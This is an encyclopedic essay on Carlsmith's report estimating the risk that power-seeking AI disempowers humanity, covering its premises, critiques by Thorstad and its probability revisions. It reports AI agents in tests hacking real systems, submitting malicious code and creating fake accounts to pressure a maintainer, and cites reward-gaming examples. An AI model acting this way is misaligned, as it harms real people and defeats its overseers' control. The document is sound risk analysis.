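# Joseph Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"

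## The report and the concepts it defines

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a report by Joseph Carlsmith on whether advanced AI systems could permanently take power from humanity, against their builders' intentions. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and made the draft public in April 2021. He set out the case for concern as six premises and gave each a probability. He multiplied these to estimate about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and raised his estimate to over 10% in May 2022.

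The report belongs to "Worldview Investigations", a project within Open Philanthropy in which staff wrote down and examined the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive, Tom Davidson studied whether it could set off explosive economic growth, and Carlsmith studied the danger it might pose. The team hoped that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust its staff or advisers could follow the reasoning and either accept it or show where it went wrong. That hope probably explains the report's numbered premises and many definitions. Carlsmith added that the views were his own, not the institution's, and that they were rough and unstable.

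Carlsmith posted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to the preprint server arXiv in June 2022, with a note of the higher estimate. A shorter version, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", is chapter 22 of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection on the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority today. The philosopher David Thorstad is one of the book's three editors and a critic of the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he takes the premises from the chapter and describes the 2021 argument as a slightly expanded version of the same one, so objections to either text generally apply to both.

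Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Carlsmith moved to the AI company Anthropic that month. According to Forethought's biography of him, he works there on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave.

### The six premises

Every premise concerns the period up to 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. Published reviews of the report use the short names below. "APS systems" are, roughly, very capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works in the real world; the exact definition follows the list.

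1. Timelines: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, and together they will cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars.
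5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a wide sense. In his example, people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood. There are then incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would be as happy with a fireproof one. Similarly, the second premise could be true even if nobody particularly wants an AI system that plans, as long as such systems are the cheapest way to get work done or arise as a by-product of training. The trillion-dollar threshold is a rough marker of scale, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

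The conditions change what a reader has to judge. The fifth premise, that AI will disempower nearly everyone, applies to a world in which people have already built APS systems, deployed unsafe ones and suffered a trillion dollars of harm from them. A reader who judged it without those conditions might well give it a tiny probability. Thorstad leaves the conditions out, which doesn't affect his argument, because he attacks an idea that supports the third and fourth premises and doesn't need to multiply probabilities. The conditions are essential for calculating an overall probability.

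### What counts as an APS system

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. This bar is lower than "human-level AI" and far lower than "superintelligence", Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. A system that could hack better than anyone alive but do little else would qualify. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low, accepting that some systems above it would not be very threatening. This makes the first premise easier to accept and the fifth harder.

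Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, using some picture of which actions lead to which outcomes and choosing actions whose outcomes rate well by certain criteria. An AI system qualifies if it comes close enough to this that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it works this way, even if it contains no explicit procedure of this sort. It need not plan all the time, have one simple goal, or be a single program. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates the role of chief executive with several programs, including one that forecasts earnings, another that drafts plans, and a third that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. Together they plan in pursuit of long-term earnings,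 though no single program does. A program that only writes out a business plan on request does not qualify, because it does not choose its output to promote an objective.

A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and whether it uses that knowledge when it plans.

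Carlsmith applied these definitions to systems of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and uses it to choose moves, both count as agentic planners. Neither has strategic awareness, because AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board and MuZero's covers only its games. Carlsmith thought that various self-driving cars also plan without strategic awareness, though he had not looked into them closely. Thermostats and forest fires do not plan. AlphaStar carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, but whether it represents the distant consequences of its moves or does something simpler that looks similar from outside seemed to him an open question. He was equally unsure about GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text, because such a model might do something like planning internally without its output showing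 whether it did. Even a language model with an excellent understanding of the world would meet the definitions only if it used that understanding to make plans.

The unclear cases point to a weakness that Carlsmith himself identified. He named confusion about agency and planning as one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. He also acknowledged trying to define the terms so that, by default, one should expect a system to seek power if power would help it reach its objectives and it is in a position to see this. This makes the later steps of the argument easier to support but the first two premises harder, because they now require that people will build systems that plan in this demanding sense. The argument fails if it uses a loose notion of planning to establish that APS systems are coming and a strict one to establish that they are dangerous.

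### Misaligned behaviour and power-seeking

Carlsmith's argument concerns misaligned behaviour, which he defines as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that arises specifically from problems with the system's objectives. If a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it was wrong about whether a share would rise, the loss is unintended, but the behaviour is not misaligned, because the system was pursuing the intended objective. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

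The line is not sharp, and Carlsmith offers no rigorous method for drawing it. He also leaves "intended" vague, but assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting shutdown ordered through the proper channels generally count as unintended. If a developer thinks a system is quite likely to seek power and releases it anyway, Carlsmith classes the result as unintended, though he concedes that this is not particularly principled. The classification matters because reckless deployment is one of the routes to disaster that he takes most seriously. He suggests that if the distinction broke down altogether, one could discuss unintended or catastrophic behaviour without speaking of alignment.

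Other writers define misalignment by a system's goals. Thorstad cites Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. By that standard, a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned even if this never affected its behavior, whereas on Carlsmith's definition it would have to do something its designers did not intend.

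Misaligned behaviour can do serious harm without endangering humanity as a whole. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system in charge of an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a fault in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system does not try to extend or keep its control, and it does not resist when the engineers come to replace it. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or obstructed the engineers. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, such as money, computing resources or influence over people.

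Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because it removes the usual limits on the damage an accident can do. A faulty system that does not seek power can do only as much damage as its existing position allows, and people can correct it once they notice. Some misaligned power-seeking would still be only a modest problem, such as a police robot that pinned down the wrong person but otherwise took instructions. Whether misaligned systems will tend to seek power is the question of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different objectives will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any objective.

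### Full and practical PS-alignment

"PS" stands for power-seeking. A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers meant it to use, such as a text prompt. Direct tampering with the system's internals does not count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. The range of inputs is still enormous, and Carlsmith includes ones involving a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting a bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond.

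A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not seek power in misaligned ways on any of the inputs it will actually receive. Full PS-alignment guarantees this but is not necessary for it. Designers can widen the range of inputs on which the system behaves well, or they and others can prevent it from receiving the remaining inputs, for instance by limiting what it has access to. Practical PS-alignment therefore depends partly on the system's circumstances, and a system can lose it when they change.

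Carlsmith's argument requires only a failure of practical PS-alignment. A system that would seize power only in situations it never encounters will never do so, which is why the third premise compares systems by how they would behave if deployed. A sceptic can accept that full PS-alignment is out of reach, as Carlsmith thinks it may well be, and still reject the third premise by arguing that developers will be able to predict and control what their systems encounter. But even a long record of good behaviour in testing does not establish practical PS-alignment, because deployment may bring inputs that the tests did not include.

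Neither kind of alignment makes a system good, or even safe. A house-cleaning robot can be PS-aligned without sharing its owner's politics. Carlsmith also imagines Bob, who wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and builds a machine, Fred, with the same aim. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as it keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if it kills Bob by mistake.

### Existential catastrophe and the limits of the argument

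For the last premise, Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, but so could a future in which people survive without any say in what happens. In a talk for Harvard Effective Altruism in March 2022, Carlsmith described an existential risk more simply, as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and everything humans might do with it. The report defines the catastrophe more loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilisation could realistically develop, and he admits to trouble with the details, which he leaves unresolved. If "potential" means the best future still open, then a future that a tyrant could choose but never will might count as open. If it means the expected value of the future, then merely learning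 that the universe is smaller than astronomers had thought could count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith stresses that he is concerned with unintentional disempowerment, because humanity might one day knowingly decide to share power with AI systems, and that could be the right choice.

Carlsmith's argument excludes cases in which people use AI to seize power or do harm, and cases in which misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. He also sets aside systems that might come to value power for its own sake. His probability therefore covers only one type of disaster before a set date, and an estimate of the total risk from AI would have to include the others.

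Carlsmith's argument also doesn't rely on some assumptions that readers of earlier work on AI risk may expect. An agentic planner need not maximise expected utility, which means always picking the action with the highest probability-weighted value. AI progress need not be sudden, and no system has to improve itself in a runaway loop. He thinks a rapid take-off, a fast rise from moderately advanced AI to far more powerful AI, would make matters worse, but that serious risk remains without one. A single AI doesn't have to take over the world either. Many competing systems of similar ability could together leave humans with no power, much as chimpanzees have little influence over the earth even though no one person or institution rules it.

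## The case for and against each premise

### Timelines

Carlsmith hardly argued for the first premise. He cited forecasts by colleagues, experts in surveys and a public prediction site, and invited readers to substitute their own. As of late 2026, a better test is to compare existing AI agents with his definition of an APS system.

The definition first requires a system to outperform the best humans on at least one task that brings power. The clearest case is persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In research, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science that specialists had failed to solve for years, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*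 (2026). The evidence on hacking is strong but less direct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours, but this estimate doesn't compare the model with the best human hackers.

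Current models also show agentic planning. In July 2026 AISI gave a later model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This behaviour meets Carlsmith's standard for planning because it is easiest to predict by supposing that the model chooses steps for their results.

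Strategic awareness is harder to establish, because the system must use its understanding of the real world when it plans. Pressuring the maintainer required some grasp of how people respond to each other. But when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It may therefore have had the relevant knowledge without using it in its plans. Carlsmith does not require a system to plan strategically all the time, so the best agents of 2026 plausibly qualify, though strategic awareness is the most doubtful of his conditions. That nearly settles the first premise, but it supports the others much less, because he set such a low threshold.

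### Incentives

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to build APS systems, and puts most weight on their usefulness. Tasks such as running a business or designing an experiment require choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. Available techniques may also lead developers toward APS systems. Many useful tasks come with little training data, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to train one general agent and then adapt it. Finally, planning may arise as a by-product, even in a system trained only to predict text, and a model that learns from the internet is bound to learn a good deal about its own situation.

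The main objection is that specialised systems could do the work instead. Carlsmith takes much of this case from Eric Drexler, who defended such systems in 2019, and from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to need a plan, and a specialised tool usually beats a general one, as the best cameras beat the camera in a phone. Larger jobs could be divided among narrow programs, with people checking the work in between. In support of this objection, Carlsmith adds that people have often wrongly predicted that machines would need a certain ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, one might have expected automated driving to require a broad understanding of the world, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little.

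Carlsmith replies that generality has advantages too. A single assistant is easier to deal with than separate ones for email, travel and scheduling, and a flexible robot remains useful after the factory changes its product. Narrow programs can also combine to form a planner, as in his example of an automated chief executive, and firms will be tempted to remove human checkers who slow the system down. The market has since moved towards the kind of systems he describes, and AISI reports that models increasingly carry out long tasks without human supervision. Drexler could still be right that specialised systems will do most of the economy's work, but that is compatible with the second premise. Carlsmith expects specialised systems to be common and to help control the riskier ones.

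### Alignment difficulty

To achieve practical PS-alignment, designers have to give a system objectives that are safe on a wide range of inputs and keep it from encountering inputs outside that range, both of which Carlsmith thinks are hard.

One problem with objectives is that designers usually have to train on a proxy, which is correlated with what they want but not the same. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to race a boat by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained on human approval to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping. The second case is more worrying for advanced AI, because people cannot reliably reward good behaviour if they cannot tell it from behaviour that looks good.

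In an analysis of its hacking tests, AISI found that every model attempted to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. It inferred that training methods, including alignment training, have a large influence on cheating. These findings give some support to both sides, because more capable models still cheat but do not clearly cheat more, and developers seem able to influence the behavior.

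Carlsmith's second problem would remain even if the reward captured exactly what the designers wanted. Machine learning selects systems that score well, without directly controlling what they aim at. For example, a system trained to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit might learn to look for green arrows. It would score perfectly until someone moved the arrow. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but produced people who want sex and use birth control. A proxy may be easier to learn than the real goal and give quicker feedback. On the other hand, a system sophisticated enough to understand the real goal might perform best if it cared about that goal, and developers can search for inputs that show when it has learned the wrong one.

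If designers can't make a system's objectives safe, they can limit what it is able to do. A system that excels at cancer research but cannot hack or manipulate people is less dangerous and may be just as good at curing cancer. But developers have strong incentives to make leading systems more capable, so a method that works only on weak ones soon becomes obsolete. Designers can also control a system's circumstances, much as an employer hires a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. These controls stop working once the system is better at hacking than its operators are at security.

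Three features make all this harder than ordinary safety engineering:

- Opacity: engineers understand the physics of a bridge, but developers often cannot explain how a trained model does what it does. They choose its design, its size and its training process, and then have to run experiments to find out what it knows and how it is likely to behave. Carlsmith expects this understanding to improve, but developers can train larger models without waiting for it.
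- Adversarial behaviour: an aeroplane does not try to pass its inspection. A system with the wrong objectives might, if passing would get it deployed. Carlsmith cites simulated organisms that evolved to stop replicating when they were in a test environment, because the experimenter deleted fast replicators there.
- Stakes of error: people made aircraft safe partly by learning from crashes. An AI system that copies itself and gathers resources would be more like an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain the longer it is loose.

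A sceptic can accept all these difficulties and still reject the premise, because it holds only if safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would want to deploy. Strong selection against visible power-seeking might remove most of the tendency, and testing would expose many of the remaining cases. Carlsmith regards this as a real possibility, but replies that testing cannot cover everything a system will encounter in a changing world, and that people may find a system useful enough to deploy despite their doubts.

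### Does a system with bad objectives seek power?

Misaligned objectives need not lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith connects the two through instrumental convergence, arguing that a system with a problematic objective has a reason to seek power if it understands that power would help. Following Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, he lists several goals such a system might have: surviving, keeping its objectives unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. In a simple example, AI players that OpenAI trained at hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock down blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding.

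One objection is that people plan and understand power, yet most don't try to take over anything. Carlsmith answers that this reflects their circumstances. Most people have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, and laws and moral scruples restrain them. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because they are unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. An AI system that could gain power easily would be in the second position. Others object that humans want power because evolution favoured those who did. Carlsmith replies that his argument relies on the usefulness of power, not on human nature. He allows that training might prevent power-seeking by actively discouraging it, which evolution did not do.

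Thorstad objected in June 2026 that the argument moves between claims of very different strength. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit adds that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe depends on a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that far fewer people would want to rule the world.

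The bank and check examples are compatible. Picking up the check requires no sacrifice and hurts nobody, so the example shows only that people take power when nothing they value stands in the way. Whether an AI system would take power at humanity's expense depends on how much it cares about harming humanity. Thorstad therefore asks for evidence that training will produce badly rather than slightly misaligned systems. They would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that it outweighed everything else. He argues that the usual examples of faulty objectives come from very simple systems and do not show misalignment this severe.

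But he may be demanding more than Carlsmith's argument requires, since many systems could together leave people with no power even if none of them aimed at anything like world domination.

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, and Thorstad examines the best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states. It receives a reward R(s) in each state s and discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. V*(s, γ) stands for the largest total discounted reward available from s. They define the power of a state as

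Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power on "most" reward functions, which they count by swapping rewards between states. Suppose that an agent must end up in one of four states and one of these is shutdown. If four different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the cases. In that sense, most agents would avoid it.

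Thorstad doubts that much about real systems follows from this theorem. An agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. The result also depends on how one defines the states. If we replace shutdown with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same theorem implies that most agents will choose to count sheep. His strongest objection is that nobody assigns values to an AI system at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but a decent person's preference for helping is not a matter of luck. These objections to the theorem seem right, but they leave Carlsmith's own argument largely intact because it does not depend on objectives being random. He bases his assumption that some objectives are problematic on the problems with proxies and search.

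### Moral answers and conduct

Thorstad replies that modern language models understand morality and instructions far better than the systems in the boat race and the maze, so they should be less likely to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the consequences. He tested this with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, then asked whether it would infect all living humans. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm.

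This is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem. Carlsmith had already accepted in 2021 that advanced systems would understand what people want. His concern was whether they would pursue it, and the AISI incident bears directly on that. In their re-created versions of the exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A model's answer to a moral question in a chat is therefore weak evidence of what it would do as an agent in the middle of a task.

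The incident is not evidence that AI systems want power over humanity. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective, finding a piece of data. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it wanted lasting control of anything. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had left internet access on, turned safeguards off and misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reported that AISI believed this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Even so, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that it was unclear at first when the agent understood that it was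 acting in the real world. The later experiments weaken the excuse that it sincerely believed everything was simulated, but they do not rule out that belief.

The incident supports a modest form of Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include hacking, impersonating humans and getting people to do things for the system. The agent did or attempted all of these because they would help with an ordinary task, and its apparent scruples didn't stop it. The incident does not come close to establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is a far larger claim.

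### High-impact failures

If safe systems are hard to build, people might not use the unsafe ones. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that killed the cat, and Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion in direct costs. He accepts that obviously faulty systems will not be widely used, but he thinks the dangerous ones will be those that perform very well in testing.

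Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for their clients, but they would take power given a good enough opportunity. In a pandemic there would be enormous pressure to use them. Each client would gain a great deal and bear only a small part of the risk, and anyone who refused could lose to a rival who used them. Over time, more developers would be able to build AI systems that pose a similar risk, and it takes only a few reckless developers to cause a disaster. But drug companies compete fiercely without a race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulation, liability and the market prevent one, and Carlsmith leaves open whether the same will be true of AI.

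The strongest reason for doubt is that smaller failures should come first and give people time to react. Carlsmith expects these warning shots but thinks they may not be enough. Developers might fix only the symptoms. For example, a system punished for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that someone would detect. More capable systems will also make fewer visible mistakes, whether or not they are safer. And some people will ignore the warnings, as has happened with climate change. Emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and scientific consensus was growing by the 1980s.

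The AI cybersecurity incidents of 2026 look like early warning shots, and they show how easily people can miss one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests that the company believed were offline. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth, from January, came to light only in August. Incidents at OpenAI, Meta and AISI had different causes, but Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

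AISI and Anthropic also took corrective action. AISI contained its incident within about an hour, halted related tests, and has since stopped enabling internet access by default. Anthropic extended its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These steps required little sacrifice and addressed mistakes that hardly anyone wanted to repeat. They do not show how companies would respond if caution meant giving up a very profitable product.

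### Disempowerment

Misaligned AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without ending human control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and people remained in charge throughout. To disempower humanity, misaligned systems would have to gain power and keep it against opposition. That would take computing power and money, and probably factories, laboratories and human labour, all of which are hard to acquire in secret. A system that outperforms the best individual may still lose to a large organisation with good technology, possibly including aligned AI. Misaligned systems might also compete with one another.

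A disaster on this scale would also change how people behave. Governments could recall products, ban some kinds of automation or reach agreements that had seemed impossible. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

But the premise applies to a world in which several of these defences have already failed. If capabilities were rising quickly, there would be little time to learn from the disaster. If safety made systems slower or more expensive, careful developers, including those using aligned AI for defence, would be at a disadvantage. Some systems might behave well for years, until disorder caused by others gave them an opportunity. Copies of a system could coordinate better than human groups, and an automated economy would leave them less dependent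 on people. Humans might save something by agreeing to share power, though a system that had already taken some against their wishes would have reason to take more.

None of this makes the final step inevitable. The premise depends mainly on whether people can overcome the difficulty of building safe systems, which causes the failures, or can only deal with each failure as it occurs.

### Catastrophe

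The last premise can be disputed because a world run by AI would not have to be a bad one. Intelligent beings might converge on the same moral truths, though Carlsmith does not expect this. He argues that if someone programs a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to conclude that it ought to win, let alone that it ought to reduce poverty. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents would learn to cooperate for mutual benefit, but he would not want to depend on it if those agents were much more powerful than humans. The AI systems might also be conscious and live happy lives, or share some human values. Thorstad mentions other grounds for rejecting the premise, including the view that creating happy people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. On that view, losing a long human future matters much less.

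Carlsmith's main response is that humanity should choose such a future knowingly, if at all. He also thinks that AI systems might deserve moral concern and that humans have no deep right to rule them. The first point is a good reason to avoid accidental disempowerment, but it does not show that the result would be catastrophic in his sense, because a future nobody chose could still turn out well. The premise therefore depends on a judgement that AI systems with unintended objectives and a willingness to take power from humans would be unlikely to create a future of comparable value.

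## How the 5 percent was calculated, revised and disputed

Each of Carlsmith's premises assumes the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives the chance that all six are true. The probabilities are his credences, meaning degrees of personal confidence rather than measured frequencies. He questioned himself repeatedly over several weeks and looked at the medians and spread of his answers. In his March 2022 talk, he said one question was whether he would rather win $10,000 if a given claim were true or if he drew a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls were red. Someone who prefers the urn has a credence below 70% in the claim.

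The table lists the credences in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* with Carlsmith's main reason for doubting each premise. The running product is the chance that a premise and all earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Credence | Main reason for doubt | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | None given; the figure is his own forecast of AI progress | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful for many tasks | 52% |
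| Alignment difficulty | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may work well, and tests may expose unsafe systems | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | Warning shots should come first, and people have strong reasons to avoid such costly mistakes | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is far less than the loss of all human power | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | None given; he had not thought about this premise much | 5.1% |

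The two credences of 40% lower the result most. If both were 100% and the others stayed the same, the product would be 32%.

Carlsmith did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market. He assigned them probabilities anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" means very different things to different people, and numbers help people see where they disagree.

### How firm the number is

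When Carlsmith entered low and high credences for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying six uncertain numbers can easily produce a range that wide. If all six credences were equal, 46% each would give 1% and 86% each would give 40%. His own central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In the talk, he said that in some moods he could reach 40% or more.

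He remarked that the variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying. One reason to agree is that an estimate of 5% can fall by only five percentage points but can rise by many more. Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the right figure was 40%, and a nine-in-ten chance that it was 5%, should give an overall probability of 8.5%.

As a check, Carlsmith included an appendix that reduces the argument to three premises. He put 65% on APS systems becoming feasible, 35% on safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 20% on deployed unsafe systems then disempowering humanity catastrophically. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the table because this version does not assume strong incentives to build such systems, and without them people would be less tempted to deploy unsafe ones. The product is 4.6%, which he again rounded to 5%. The shorter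 argument should be at least as probable as the longer one, since it requires less, so its slightly lower result is a small sign of how rough the inputs are. He also restated both versions in terms of what would keep humanity safe, in case people are reluctant to give high probabilities to alarming claims, and got about 95% for avoiding this type of catastrophe.

Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound because AI systems could seize power even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might accidentally deploy an unsafe system that did not look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity despite little incentive. A system might also seek power without meeting the full definition of an APS system. As Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), the six premises together add a fair number of assumptions, and some risky scenarios violate them.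 Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these scenarios, though he called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". But 5% is a lower bound only if one accepts his credences in the premises, and if those are too high, the true risk could be well below 5%.

Carlsmith had two general doubts about the whole argument, both of which suggest a lower number. The scenario seemed to him very specific, and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed at the time. He also discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who were far more likely than other people to be worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts when choosing his credences, so a reader who lowers the 5% because of them may be counting them twice.

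### The revision to over 10%

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 but left the six credences unchanged. He had told his Harvard audience in March that he was already above 10% and had become more worried, "especially for premises two through five", but had not settled on exact figures.

Small changes to his credences in those four premises would be enough to double Carlsmith's estimate. For example, credences of 95%, 47%, 77% and 47%, with Timelines and Catastrophe unchanged, give a product of 10%, though these are not Carlsmith's numbers. In a written exchange with Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment and thinks the danger is much greater, Carlsmith said he was considering a higher credence for Disempowerment, because a world in which AI had done a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely linked to a world in which it took over completely.

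Carlsmith gave his fullest explanation a year later, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). An overall risk of 5% and a 65% chance of APS systems by 2070 implied that humanity had about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe once such systems existed. Soon after releasing the report, he realised that he did not believe this. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more scared than an 8% chance of catastrophe would warrant.

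Carlsmith's imagined reaction is a weak reason to raise his estimate if fear is a poor guide. He points out that people with a phobia of flying should not raise their estimate of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. He decided to trust his future self on AI because that person will have seen much more evidence. But the argument mainly shows that his 5% estimate conflicted with his imagined reaction. It does not show which of the two was more accurate, or which premise he had underestimated.

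Carlsmith also admitted that such a large revision was awkward by the rules of probability. A consistent person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. Someone at 5% therefore cannot think it more than 50% likely that they will ever reach 10%, since that alone would push the average above 5%. Carlsmith had more than doubled his number within about a year, and he was unsure whether he had seen enough new evidence to justify it. He wrote that he may simply have been wrong before.

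He gave no new credences for the premises and no exact new total in any of these statements. When he left Open Philanthropy in late 2025, he wrote that the technology being developed by companies like Anthropic had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That is consistent with the 2022 figure, but it has no deadline and is not limited to the six premises, so it does not show whether his estimate has changed.

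### What changes if APS systems arrive early

The best AI agents of 2026 plausibly count as APS systems, and companies are keen to build them, so one can update Carlsmith's calculation, though this arithmetic is not his. If Timelines is set to 100% and the other credences are unchanged, the product rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. If Incentives is also set to 100%, it rises to 9.9%.

A rise of this kind does not mean that AI has turned out more dangerous than Carlsmith expected. He illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign that says so. When the sign doesn't appear, your risk rises to 10%, although you have learned nothing about the waterfall's size.

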